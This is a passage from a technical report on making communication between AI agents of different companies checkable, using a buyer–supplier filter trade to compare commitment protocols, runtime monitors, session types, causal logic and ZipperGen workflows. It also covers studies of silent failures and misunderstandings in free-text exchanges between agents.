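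Venkatraman and Singh turned this idea into a test in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*. Messages create, discharge, cancel or transfer commitments, and an observer checks whether each agent handled its commitments as the protocol requires. The agents use *vector clocks* to order messages without a shared clock. Each agent keeps a list with one counter per agent, raises its own counter at every step, and attaches the list to every message it sends. The receiver raises any counter that is lower than the incoming one to match it. An observer can then compare the lists to tell whether one message could have influenced another.

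In one example, an auctioneer offers a bucket of fish at 50, finds no taker, and lowers the price to 40. If exactly one bidder accepts, the auctioneer must sell. When a bidder accepts and then backs out, the auctioneer can establish the breach from its own record. But a bidder who accepts and gets no fish usually can't establish that the auctioneer cheated, because a second bidder may also have accepted, which releases the auctioneer from the obligation to sell. The bidders would have to pool their records to find out.

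A monitor can establish from a record of messages that an agent broke the protocol, but not that an agent is built correctly, because one with a clean record might misbehave in another run. The method also assumes that the network delivers every message and that agents don't forge the counters, which are strong assumptions when the agents are unfamiliar.

### What halting can enforce

A monitor placed between the agent and the network can stop a message before it goes out, while an observer that only reads the record can report the supplier's misbehavior only after it happens. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes what such a monitor can enforce if it can intervene only by halting the program it watches.

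The monitor observes only one run, and only the steps taken so far. It can't accept a beginning that breaks the rule, even if later steps could put it right, because the run might end before they happen. It must therefore reject every run that starts that way. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it would never act. Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, so a monitor that can only halt a program cannot enforce any other kind of rule.

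One of Schneider's examples is close to the filter trade. After a customer pays, the monitor permits the service provider to take only actions that serve that customer. The provider can't spend the money first or turn to another customer, but it can stop, and then the customer has paid for nothing. No monitor of this kind can enforce the stronger rule that service always follows payment, which is a liveness property.

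A deadline of two days would turn it into a safety property, but a monitor still couldn't enforce it by halting the supplier's program, because the clock would keep running. Schneider contrasts this with a limit counted in the program's own steps, which a monitor can enforce because a halted program takes no more steps. For example, a monitor could enforce a rule that the supplier sends at most five other messages between taking the money and sending the dispatch notice, by cutting the supplier off before the sixth. The supplier would then have obeyed the rule, but the buyer would still have no filters.

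### What editing and inserting add

Many real monitors can do more than halt a program. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied monitors that can also hold back a program's actions and insert actions on its behalf. They require the monitor's output to obey the rule (*soundness*) and any run that already obeyed the rule to keep its meaning (*transparency*). They proved that these monitors can enforce some liveness properties as well as safety properties.

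Suppose the supplier's program charges the buyer's card and then orders the shipment. A monitor could hold back the charge until the program orders the shipment, and then release both in their original order. If the program never orders a shipment, the charge never goes out. A shipping order therefore follows every charge that reaches the card, and the monitor doesn't have to set a deadline.

This works only if the program keeps running while the monitor holds its payment. In the model that Ligatti and colleagues use, the sequence of actions a program attempts is fixed, whatever the monitor does. But a supplier that ships only after payment clears would wait forever for a payment that the monitor is holding. Agents in a conversation routinely wait for each other's messages, so a monitor that withholds one can easily cause a deadlock.

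A monitor is also limited to inserting actions it can perform. It could tell the buyer that the filters have shipped, but it cannot ship them. A payment service that holds the buyer's money could insert a refund, but it needs a deadline to determine when one is due. For example, it can enforce the rule that either the supplier ships within two days or the buyer gets its money back, provided it can find out whether the supplier has shipped.

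### A monitor for each endpoint

A session type can provide the rule for a monitor to enforce. The buyer's type in the two-party trade, with payment in advance, becomes an automaton much like those that ContrAgent builds from contracts:

```
0  --- send quantity --->  1
1  --- receive price --->  2
2  --- send accept ----->  3        2  --- send decline --->  end
3  --- send money ------>  4
4  --- receive date ---->  end
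```

Suppose the buyer's model sends the money right after the quantity, before a price has arrived. The automaton is in state 1, where the only permitted event is the arrival of a price, so the monitor blocks the payment. This check requires no information about why the model tried to pay. The monitor also checks incoming messages, so if the supplier sends a dispatch date in state 1, the monitor can discard it before it reaches the buyer's program.

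With three or more parties, each endpoint gets its own monitor, derived by projection from a shared global type. *Monitoring Networks through Multiparty Session Types* (Bocchi, Chen, Demangeon, Honda and Yoshida, 2017) develops the theory of this arrangement. The monitors keep the network safe even if nobody has type-checked the endpoints' code. They allow each endpoint to send only what its local type permits, and the local types are compatible because they all come from the same global type.

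In the trade with a carrier, suppose the supplier takes the buyer's money and then sends the carrier "cancel". The buyer's monitor detects no violation, because from the buyer's side the date is merely late. The carrier's monitor detects none either, because "cancel" is one of the two labels the carrier may receive. Only the supplier's monitor records both the payment and the message to the carrier, and it blocks "cancel" because the supplier's type permits only "collect" after a payment.

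It therefore matters who runs the monitors. If the supplier's company runs the supplier's monitor, the company can switch it off. The buyer can rely on its own monitor to keep out unexpected messages, but for other guarantees it needs a monitor run by someone it trusts, such as the marketplace through which all three parties send their messages.

Monitors also guarantee less than type checking does. A type-checked buyer that has accepted a quote will send the money, because the checker found the instruction to send it in the code. A monitor can block a wrong message, but it cannot produce the right one if the buyer's model stops sending messages. Monitors can therefore still guarantee safety, but not deadlock freedom or liveness, unless they can end a stalled exchange by inserting a message such as "refund".

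*Monitoring Blackbox Implementations of Multiparty Session Protocols* (van den Heuvel, Pérez and Dobre, 2023) extends the approach to endpoints whose workings are unknown. A language model fits this setting fairly well, because a monitor needs only the messages the model receives and sends.

*From High-Level Types to Low-Level Monitors* (Amorim, Gazzillo and colleagues, 2026) applies session monitoring to drones through a system called Platum. A ground station uploads a flight plan by announcing the number of waypoints and then sending them one at a time. A bug in the ArduPilot flight software let a drone accept fewer waypoints than announced and fly a mixture of the new plan and an old one, although every message had the correct form. Platum compiles a global type into a small program that sits on the link between station and drone. The type includes conditions on the values in messages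 as well as their order, so the waypoints must arrive in sequence, and the drone may report success only after the last one. Platum needs no access to the software at either end, and its total delay is about a quarter of its predecessor's.

A similar condition could require the filter buyer's payment to equal the price times the number of units ordered, but somebody would first have to decide whether the unit is a filter or a box.

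*llmcontract*, a small Python package, applies session monitoring to language-model agents. Developers write a protocol as a line of text, and the package compiles it into an automaton that checks the direction and label of each event. After one violation it blocks all later events, so a single premature payment would end the filter order. A monitor could instead reject the payment and let the model try again. The package also can't distinguish between events that have the same direction and label. Its example of a complete agent loop labels every tool call "ToolCall", so the example protocol would allow a payment before a quote. To catch that mistake, a developer would have to label quotes and payments separately.

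### Blame between typed and untyped parties

Often only one side of an exchange has type-checked code. *Gradual session types* handle this case by letting a programmer give some channels a full session type and leave others with an unknown type. The compiler checks the typed parts in advance and inserts runtime checks wherever a message crosses between typed and untyped code.

The runtime must also check how the untyped code uses its channels. Session types rely on only one program using each end of a channel. An untyped program might hand its end to a subcontractor and then keep sending on it, and the buyer could then receive two conflicting quotes. A type checker would reject such a program, but the runtime can only detect the second use when it happens.

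Each inserted check carries a label that identifies the boundary and its two sides. When the check fails, the label determines which side gets the *blame*. If the supplier's untyped agent sends a dispatch date where the type requires a price, the supplier gets the blame. The usual theorem in gradual typing is that the fully typed side never gets the blame for a failed check. If the buyer's company type-checks its own agent, it therefore won't be at fault for a malformed exchange, even when it trades with a stranger.

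A monitor can assign blame correctly only if both agents accepted the same type. Suppose the supplier's description has an invoice between acceptance and payment, and the buyer's doesn't. When the invoice arrives, the buyer's check blames the supplier for an unexpected message. If the buyer pays before the invoice arrives, the supplier's check blames the buyer. Both checks work as designed, so the fault lies in the agreement. Checks also run only when a message crosses the boundary, so if neither agent sends anything, no check fails and neither agent is blamed, unless the type includes a deadline.

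### Decisions without a shared view

A monitor at one endpoint has only the messages that have reached it, and these may not reflect events that have already happened elsewhere. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) introduces a logic for rules that respect this limit. The logic belongs to ZipperGen, a framework that generates each agent's part of a workflow from one global program.

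Suppose the companies agree that the buyer pays once the carrier has collected the filters. The buyer's agent could use this condition to decide whether to pay:

```
@Carrier.order = order
∧  @Carrier( (status ≠ returned ∧ status ≠ waiting)  S  status = collected )
```

`@Carrier` refers to the carrier's latest event that the buyer could have learned about through a chain of messages, and S means "since". The first line checks that this event concerns the current order. The second checks that the carrier has collected the goods and has not since returned them or started on a new order. Without the check for "waiting", which marks the start of each order, collecting last month's filters could count as collecting this month's.

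Every message carries a vector clock and the latest known results for each agent so that agents can evaluate the condition. The carrier's status can therefore reach the buyer through the supplier, even if the carrier never writes to the buyer. Bollig proved that the value each agent computes locally always matches the one the logic defines, and checked the proof of the main theorem in Lean.

Bollig gives the example of a software team in which one agent runs tests and another merges the new code. The merging agent receives a report that the tests passed. A later test fails, but the report of that failure is still in transit when the agent decides, so the condition holds and the agent merges the code. A monitor with a central log, sorted by the time of sending, would have blocked the merge. The merging agent had no such log, and its decision was correct given the messages it had received.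 In the filter trade, the buyer could likewise pay while the carrier's notice of a return is in transit, and no agent could follow a rule that forbade this outright.

The monitor requires little computation. For the software team's condition, with four agents, it took between 0.05 and 0.07 milliseconds per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. With eight agents and a condition made of 128 comparisons on 128 variables, the time rose to about 3 milliseconds and the added data to 58 kilobytes. Bollig also asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write two workflows from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions worked, though one had at first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history, a mistake the model found through its own tests. The tasks did not require the model to tell one order from the next.

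Every party must run the monitoring code honestly, which is the weak point when the parties are strangers. If the supplier relays the carrier's status, it could change "returned" to "collected". The carrier could prevent this by signing its status, but the supplier could still pass on an old signed status and withhold the new one.

### A false claim of shipment

All these monitors work on labeled events, and somebody has to connect the labels to what agents do. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages covers only the ways of sending them that have been listed. The filter buyer's monitor may block the payment tool until a quote arrives, but if the model writes the company's card number in an ordinary message, the supplier can charge the card without the monitor recording a payment.

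*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a monitor can recover such events from an agent's raw tool calls. On 152 recorded runs, VIGIL found 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Session monitors have proofs rather than measured accuracy because their theory assumes that every event is already labeled correctly. Like ContrAgent, VIGIL misses anything that never appears as a tool call, such as a computation inside a script that the agent runs.

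Even with perfect labels, neither a monitor nor a type checker can detect a false dispatch date. If the supplier sends a dispatch date while the filters are still in its warehouse, the buyer's monitor moves to its final state and records a completed trade.

If a supplier reports dispatch on Tuesday and the carrier reports on Wednesday that it has collected nothing, a monitor that receives both messages can establish that they conflict. It can't establish which one is false, because the carrier may have collected the boxes and lost them. Deciding that requires evidence from outside the exchange, such as a photograph from the loading dock or a visit to the warehouse.

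Under Singh's account of commitments, the supplier became committed to the truth of its report when it reported the dispatch, so the buyer doesn't have to show that the supplier meant to deceive. The buyer needs only the recorded message and proof that the filters never left. A monitor can preserve the message with its time and sender, but it will have let the payment through long before that proof is available.

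## Which guarantees fail when there is no fixed schema

Suppose the filter buyer and the supplier never settle on an interface. Their agents write to each other in English until the filters arrive. The theorems about session types and monitors rest on five premises, which a fixed schema and protocol normally help to satisfy, and free text weakens each of them:

| Premise | In free text | What the parties lose |
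|---|---|---|
| There is a finite list of message kinds. | Any sentence can arrive. | Communication safety |
| Everyone can tell which kind a message is. | Each reader decides, and readers can disagree. | Session fidelity |
| All parties hold the same protocol. | Each party infers its own. | Deadlock freedom |
| Every endpoint is type-checked or monitored. | There is no code to check and there are no labels to monitor. | Any statement about every run |
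| Data types mean the same to everyone. | Units and terms often go unstated. | Confidence that a finished trade is the one both sides agreed to |

### Messages that nobody listed

A type checker can confirm that the supplier's program handles every reply to a quote because the type lists the replies, `accept` and `decline`. If the buyer can reply in English, it could write, "We'll take 60 now and the other 40 if the first lot fits," or offer to pay in used pallets. The possible replies are unlimited, so no checker can confirm that the program handles them all. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organizations, calls the failure surface of free-form text "essentially unconstrained".

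Language models cope with unforeseen sentences much better than ordinary programs do. A program without code for a label stops with an error, while a model nearly always writes some reply. But if an agent accepts every message, no message counts as unexpected, and communication safety is true only in an empty sense. A free conversation even has a valid session type:

```
Buyer    =  μt. !text; ?text; t
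Supplier =  μt. ?text; !text; t
```

These types are dual, so the usual theorems apply to programs that follow them, but the theorems guarantee only that the agents take turns. The agents could exchange "We'll pay as soon as you ship" and "We'll ship as soon as you pay" for a month, and every message would have the right type and arrive at the right time.

### Sentences without labels

With a fixed schema, the supplier's program identifies a message by comparing a short string in it with those on its list, so the buyer can be certain of the result. A message written as a sentence has no such string, so the supplier's model has to choose a label for it.

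Suppose both companies use the version of the protocol that allows haggling, and the buyer's agent writes, "40 works for us if you can ship by Friday." It sends this as a counter-offer and waits for an answer. The supplier's agent interprets it as `accept` and waits for payment. Each agent correctly follows the protocol from the state it has inferred, and the trade deadlocks.

Session fidelity fails when the supplier misreads the buyer's sentence, because the two agents are then in different branches of the protocol. Deadlock freedom fails as a result, since its proof relies on every message moving the sender and the receiver into matching states. Monitors don't solve this, because a monitor must also label the sentence before it can check whether the protocol allows it. The buyer's monitor could approve the sentence as a counter-offer while the supplier's approves it as an acceptance.

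### One document and several programs

In a free conversation, each agent infers the rules from the other's messages and its own assumptions. There is no global type to project and no local types to compare. Writing the agreement down helps, but each company's model still has to turn the text into behavior. *Self-Evolving Agent Communication Protocols* (Emilov, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measured how often models do this in the same way.

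Emilov built DelftClaw, a system in which agents send one another protocols as text documents. Each document specifies the byte layout of every message, describes in prose what the receiver should do with it, and ends with worked examples. An agent's model turns the document into Python code, and the agent uses the code only if it reproduces every example. Otherwise, the agents fall back on plain messages. In Agora's documents, examples are optional.

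In the first experiment, three Claude models implemented four fixed protocols (echo, content, payment and file transfer). Emilov compared the programs with a hand-written reference, first on normal messages and then on inputs chosen to strain them. All 360 programs passed their examples and behaved as the reference did. This is good evidence that models can implement clear prose reliably, although some of the agreement came from models writing identical programs. In one setting, only 3% of the pairs of programs differed in their source code.

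Agents that negotiate a new protocol have no reference to match, so Emilov also had the models write protocols of their own or extend an existing one. This produced 720 documents. The model that wrote each document implemented it twice, and a different model implemented it once. Between 84% and 89% of these programs passed their examples, depending on the model and its settings. The table shows how often a pair of programs made from the same document behaved the same way:

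| Protocol | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | 96% | 84% |
| Content | 86% | 76% |
| Payment | 92% | 92% |
| File transfer | 79% | 24% |

The payment result is encouraging for the filter trade because using different models made no difference. But about one pair in twelve still behaved differently, whereas two programs type-checked against one global type would follow the same protocol in every run. In file transfer, the most complex of the four protocols, most pairs of different models disagreed.

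Agreement may well be harder between agents from companies that have had no previous contact. All three models in this test came from Anthropic, while two such companies could easily use different vendors. Emilov's documents also fixed the form of every message, so the agents had a schema, and the programs could differ only where the documents used prose to describe what to do next. In free conversation, they could also differ on the form of the messages.

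Agreement between two programs also doesn't show that either is right. If both companies use the same model and it reads "quotes 40 for the filters" as a price per filter, their programs will agree, even if the supplier's owner meant a price per box.

### Endpoints that nobody can check

A company whose model composes each message can't rely on type checking, but if there is a schema and a protocol, it can put a monitor in front of the model instead. In free conversation, this substitute fails too, because the monitor has no reliable message labels and no agreed automaton to check them against.

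Without a fixed schema, a company can still test its purchasing agent, but a success rate measured with other agents may not hold for a new supplier's agent. The company can also keep checking calls to its own payment tool, though these checks don't cover what the agents agree to in conversation.

### Meaning was never guaranteed

The theorems don't depend on the premise about data types. Communication safety, session fidelity and deadlock freedom still hold even if the buyer records the supplier's price per filter as a price per box.

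Two sides can misunderstand each other even with a fixed schema. *Beyond Message Passing* discusses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which each tool publishes a schema for its inputs. A tool named `book_flight` can require a date and a destination in the right format. The survey calls this a "syntactic-level guarantee" because the schema doesn't ensure that both sides mean the same thing by a booking. For example, one side might think the tool pays for the seat, while the other thinks it only holds the seat for a day.

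Schemas mostly rely on ordinary prose to explain what their fields mean. Schlapbach (2026), in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, traces this practice to a framework Google introduced in 2019, which let a dialogue system use an unfamiliar service by reading plain-language descriptions of the service's functions and fields. MCP tools have similar descriptions. A program can check that a price is a number, but a person or model has to read "price per filter, excluding tax" to know what the number means.

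A fixed schema never guaranteed shared meaning, but free text changes who interprets the wording and how often. A programmer who connects a company to a supplier's interface reads the description once, can phone the supplier about anything unclear, and tests the code before release. Every later order then uses the same interpretation. A model in free conversation interprets the words again each time, so it could get the unit right in one order and wrong in the next.

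### Failures that show and failures that don't

If each party waits for the other to act first, the buyer doesn't pay and the supplier doesn't ship. Somebody will notice within days, and the usual result is a delay. If the buyer reads 40 per filter as 40 per box, it pays 400 and the supplier may ship all 100 filters. Every format check passes, and monitors at both ends would record a completed trade. Nobody discovers the missing 3,600 until someone compares the payment with the invoice.

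Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, measured how often failures stay hidden in this way. They ran small teams of agents on 100 tasks, including online shopping, programming and office work, and deliberately interfered with messages between the agents. They counted a failure as silent if the agents carried on without any immediate sign of trouble and the task later failed. Of 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% were silent, but the share depended heavily on the fault:

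| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the message is missing | 76.2% |
| The content is altered | 26.3% |
| An old message arrives in place of the new one | 10.0% |
| A request is lost | 2.3% |
| Results are lost or miss their deadline | 0% |

A missing message usually leaves somebody waiting, while a damaged one lets the work continue. The two failures in the filter trade differ in the same way.

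The missing-content cases made up 69.6% of silent failures, and a check for required fields could have caught many of them. In one, a verifying agent accepted a message that had lost three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was still correct, and the run counted as a failure only because the evidence was missing. These cases are therefore better evidence of the value of a schema than of the harm done by a misunderstanding.

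In about three-quarters of the failures with altered content, the altered message was rejected or the run stopped at once, which makes the figure for altered content less alarming. But a price in the wrong unit is probably harder to spot than many experimental alterations, since 40 is a plausible price in either unit. The researchers also caused the faults themselves, so their figures don't measure how often agents misunderstand each other in normal use.

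Adding a second route for the same information helped far more than changing the model. When the agent that made the final decision also received the evidence directly, 53.0% of the runs with a fault succeeded, compared with about 3% in the other two arrangements. On a matched set of runs, switching to this arrangement fixed between 19.3% and 27.0% of failures, while switching models fixed at most 4.5%. All three models were fairly inexpensive, and a leading model might have done better, but it still could not have used evidence that never reached it. In the filter trade, the buyer could get a similar benefit by having the carrier report to it directly as well as through the supplier.

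### How accurate a classifier would have to be

Much of the argument so far depends on sentences having no labels, but a capable model can add them. Today's best models would correctly label nearly every message in an ordinary filter order. Developers could then run the usual monitor on the labels and get most of the old guarantees back, though these would hold almost always instead of always.

How close this comes to "always" depends on the length of the exchange. If a model misreads each message with probability e, and its errors are independent, the probability of at least one misreading in n messages is:

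```
1 − (1 − e)^n
```

| Error rate per message | 5 messages | 50 messages | 500 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% |

If 1% of messages are misread, about 39% of 50-message exchanges contain at least one misreading. A simple filter order takes only five messages. At an error rate of 0.1% per message, about one order in 200 would contain a misreading, and many companies would accept that for a purchase of this size.

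Longer exchanges require a lower error rate per message. To keep the risk of a misreading below 1% over 50 messages, the model may misread only about one message in 5,000. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 test messages without an error, and those messages would have to resemble the ones a new supplier will send.

The assumption of independence probably makes these figures too high. An agent that misreads "on shipment" once is likely to misread it throughout the conversation, just as agents running the same model tend to fail on the same tasks. Mistakes then cluster in fewer exchanges. If 1% of messages contain an error, the share of 50-message exchanges with at least one error could range from 1%, if all the errors fall in the same exchanges, to 50%, if no exchange has more than one.

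*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) tests the same formula on 1,012 recorded runs of five multi-agent systems. It estimates that about one in sixteen instructions between agents led to work that missed the point. At that rate, about half of all runs with eleven instructions would contain at least one such failure. Failures became more common as the number of instructions grew, but the evidence for this was strong in only one of the five systems. The true rate may also be lower, because runs that go wrong tend to generate extra instructions. An instruction also differs from a message in a filter order because it can describe a whole task.

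### Mistakes that agents survive

The formula gives the chance that an exchange contains a mistake, which can be much higher than the chance that it ends badly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates in which several open-weight models tried to agree on an answer. Of 500 sampled debates that ended with the right answer, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of successful debates and 35% of failed ones, but agents failed to recover from errors in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones.

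A filter trade gives agents fewer chances to recover than a debate does. Debaters can change their answer until the last round, while a buyer that has paid the wrong amount must ask for its money back. But agents should often be able to repair misreadings that come up before anyone pays or ships.

Evidence from practice is mixed. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classified the problems practitioners encountered with these systems and found that only 2.6% concerned communication. But *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites research in which poor coordination between agents caused about a third of failures.

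The 2.6% figure covers badly formed messages, broken connections and messages that never arrived, all of which developers can see. The one-in-three figure includes agents that drifted away from their task, withheld information or failed to ask for clarification. A developer might well report a misread price as a wrong result without tracing it to the conversation. The low figure therefore suggests that visible failures are rare, but it gives little evidence about how often silent ones occur.

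### Asking what the other agent meant

When a message is unclear, people ask about it. *Beyond Message Passing* gives the example of a travel agent who is told to book a flight to Springfield and asks whether the customer means Illinois or Massachusetts. One question about the unit would likewise settle the price of the filters.

The survey, from April 2026, compared 18 agent protocols on nine features, mainly by reading their specifications. At least twelve explicitly support schemas, but only A2A, Agora and PXP explicitly support clarification. At least ten offer little or no support for it, so developers have to add it through prompts or their own code. Despite this gap, agents can still ask questions over any channel that carries text, though experiments are needed to show whether they do.

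In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model different halves of a puzzle, let them talk for up to 50 exchanges, and compared their score with that of a single copy that had the whole puzzle. Across 32 kinds of puzzle, the weakest of the 11 models lost roughly half of their solo success when working in pairs. Failed pairs more often invented facts, neglected to ask each other for information, or accepted an answer without working it out again.

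The loss shrank steadily as models became more capable, which counts against the pessimistic argument. The tests included models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the leading models of late 2026 may well lose less. When the researchers added four rules to the prompt, including one to ask the partner for missing facts, the pairs recovered about 38% of the loss. With only the other three rules, they recovered about 18%, although the margins of error overlap.

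All 11 models lost the most on spatial puzzles, the type most like the price ambiguity. In these puzzles, the partners may describe the same grid from different starting corners, so the same coordinates refer to different squares. The added rules also recovered the smallest share of the loss here, about 27%. A duty to ask for missing facts helps less when neither agent realizes that anything is missing. Each already has a complete set of coordinates, just as the buyer and supplier each have a price.

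Agents from different companies face a further difficulty because neither can inspect the other's private records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in this setting, across 488 scenarios ranging from legal work to contract negotiation. The runs used 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier research had mostly studied teams of agents working for a single owner.

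No agent in these runs went back to a source on its own initiative to check another agent's factual claim. Some agents noticed contradictions but did not act on them. A merchant told one shopping agent that an item would be back in stock in 18 days, while the warehouse's records listed units as available. The agent noted the conflict but still abandoned the purchase.

The parties' final records also disagreed when they should have matched. A fact could be mentioned in the conversation but not reach the corresponding field in either party's records. For example, the supplier's agent could clearly write "per filter", and the buyer's system could still store 40 as the price of a box. Replacing the A2A connection with a simple relay did not systematically change the results, which suggests that the problem lay in what the agents wrote and how they handled the messages.

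Some agents avoided the problem by reading the terms back to each other line by line before filing them, and many contract negotiations ended in valid agreements with matching records. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe which failures occur but do not claim to measure how common each one is. Their results show that current agents can't be relied on to check the terms with each other unless told to, but not that agents usually misunderstand each other.

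A fixed field for the unit would solve part of the problem. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes whether a message format can hold the necessary information, whether the sender includes it, and whether the recipient uses it correctly. A required unit field gives the unit a place in the message and makes the supplier enter something there, but the buyer's agent must still use it correctly.

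In free conversation, the buyer's agent has to remember to check the unit without being prompted. It will ask if it notices that 40 could mean two different prices, or if its owner has told it to always confirm the unit before paying.

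## Turning a negotiated text into a protocol that can be checked

The two agents could negotiate in English, have a model translate the result into a formal protocol, and run a checker on that protocol before anyone pays or ships. The buyer's agent then wouldn't have to notice every ambiguity during the negotiation. If the check fails, the agents negotiate again, which takes only a few more messages.

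A protocol can pass such a check and still lead to a bad trade, because there are three separate things to find out about it:

| Question | A failure in the filter trade | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the protocol well formed? | Each side waits for the other to act. | A program, for every possible run |
| Does each endpoint follow it? | The supplier's agent asks for the money twice. | A type checker, a monitor, or code generated from the protocol |
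| Is it faithful to the agreement? | The protocol sets 40 per box, and the supplier meant 40 per filter. | Only the parties, though tests can supply evidence |

A formal protocol is *faithful* if it matches what the parties meant by the text it came from. No program can decide whether it does, because the parties' meaning exists only in their heads, their instructions and an English text.

### ZipperGen's global workflows

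ZipperGen, the framework for which Bollig designed the causal logic, guarantees that a protocol is well formed and generates the code that sends and receives its messages. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, describe its language. Message sequence charts are a telecommunications standard that draws each participant as a vertical line and each message as an arrow between two lines. ZipperGen's textual version, a *global workflow*, has six forms:

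```
P ::=  ε                               do nothing
    |  msg A(x) → B(y)                 A sends x, and B stores it as y
    |  act A : y = f(x)                A computes y from x
    |  P1; P2                          do P1, then P2
    |  if c@B then P1 else P2          B decides which one to do
    |  while c@B do P1 exit P2         B decides whether to repeat P1
```

An action `f` can be a model call, a tool call, ordinary code or a decision by a person. The language specifies the types of `f`'s inputs and outputs and treats everything inside `f` as opaque. Results about the messages therefore hold for any model output of the right type. Every branch and loop has an *owner*, the agent whose name follows the `@`, and only the owner evaluates the condition.

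Here is the trade with a carrier, with payment in advance and most variable declarations left out:

```
workflow filter_order(n: int @ Buyer, address: str @ Buyer) -> str {
  msg Buyer(n, address) -> Supplier(n, address)
  act Supplier : (price, unit) = quote(n)
  msg Supplier(price, unit) -> Buyer(price, unit)
  act Buyer : accept = decide(n, price, unit)
  if accept@Buyer then {
    act Buyer : receipt = pay(n, price, unit)
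    msg Buyer(receipt) -> Supplier(receipt)
    msg Supplier(address) -> Carrier(address)
    act Carrier : date = collect(address)
    msg Carrier(date) -> Buyer(result)
  } else {
    act Buyer : result = record_decline(price)
  }
  return result @ Buyer
}
```

Whoever writes the workflow in this form has to put the payment either above or below the collection, so "pays on shipment" can't stay ambiguous. They also can't write the circular wait, just as they couldn't with a global type. If the buyer's company made `decide` a human approval, the generated programs would never pay before the person approved.

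The price is less well guaranteed. This workflow has a variable for the unit only because its author thought to add one. Even with the variable, `pay` is opaque, so it could multiply a price per box by the number of filters.

### Telling the others which branch the owner took

In the global type for this trade, the designer had to add the labels "collect" and "cancel" by hand so that the carrier would learn the buyer's decision. ZipperGen adds such messages itself. Whenever an owner makes a decision, it sends a *control message* containing true or false to every other agent that appears in either branch. Projection gives the carrier this program:

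```
if Carrier(go, tag) ← Buyer then {
  recv Carrier(address) ← Supplier
  act Carrier : date = collect(address)
  send Carrier(date) → Buyer
} else { }
```

The tag identifies the branch or loop the message belongs to. It has a type that ordinary messages cannot use, so the carrier never treats a control message as an address.

Because of these messages, every workflow in the language has a projection, and the rules about merging branches are unnecessary. This helps considerably when a model writes the workflow, since the model only has to produce one well-typed text. If it wrote each agent's program separately, it would have to match every send with a receive in every branch and under every possible timing.

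Bollig and colleagues show that some such signal is unavoidable. In their example, A tosses a coin until it comes up tails, and B must perform one step for each toss that comes up heads. Only A can see the coin, so without a signal B can't know when to stop.

The automatic messages have two drawbacks. The buyer now needs a channel to the carrier, and the carrier learns of every quote the buyer turns down. Two companies that wanted to keep rejected quotes private would have to restructure the workflow, for example by having the supplier make a second decision that involves the carrier.

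### The theorem and its limits

Let P be a well-typed workflow and D the set of programs that projection derives from it. If `erase` deletes the control messages from a run, the main results are:

```
1.  For every run M of P, D has a complete run M' with erase(M') = M.
2.  For every complete run M' of D, erase(M') is a run of P.
3.  Every partial run of D is the beginning of some complete run of D.
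```

Results 1 and 2 mean that the separate programs do exactly what the workflow describes, apart from the control messages. Result 3 is deadlock freedom.

The difficult case in the proof is one piece of work followed by another, because agents don't all move on at the same time. For example, the buyer may have paid and be waiting for a date before the supplier has read the receipt. The Zipper lemma shows that the agents still in the earlier piece can always finish it in a way that fits whatever the others have started. The proof then covers each form in the grammar in turn, and the proof assistant Lean has checked all of it.

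The theorem covers only runs that end. It assumes that the owner of every loop eventually exits the loop, so it doesn't apply to a buyer that haggles forever. It also assumes that every action returns. If the model behind `decide` never returns an answer, the supplier and the carrier wait forever for a control message. Bollig and colleagues leave timeouts for future work. The proof also doesn't cover how fairly a computer divides its time among the agents.

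The Lean proof covers the mathematical definitions, while the software that people run is a separate Python program that follows those definitions closely. The program runs each agent as a thread and can store messages, decisions and results in a database, so a restarted workflow can continue from its recorded history. This helps somewhat with crashes, which the theorem does not account for. But two companies that wanted to use the program as it stands would have to agree on who hosts it.

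### Correct coordination and wrong arithmetic

ZipperGen also lets a model write the workflow at runtime. The model receives a description of the task, the names of the available workers, the rules of the language and the current input values. By default, the model may only arrange listed actions in sequence, and a developer has to explicitly permit branches, loops or new actions. ZipperGen parses the workflow, checks its types and data flow, projects it and runs it. The new workflow can't read the calling workflow's variables, but permitted actions can still affect the outside world.

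Bollig and colleagues tested this with an arithmetic problem. Each model had to distribute the calculation of (2 − 4) × (2 + 3) + 3 / (3 − x) among three calculator agents, with x equal to 2 or 3. When x is 3, the last term divides by zero, and the prompt defined the whole expression as 0 in that case. Each model did five runs of each version. After a rejection, it received the error message and could try again, up to eight attempts per run.

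| Model | Accepted on first attempt | Accepted within eight | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

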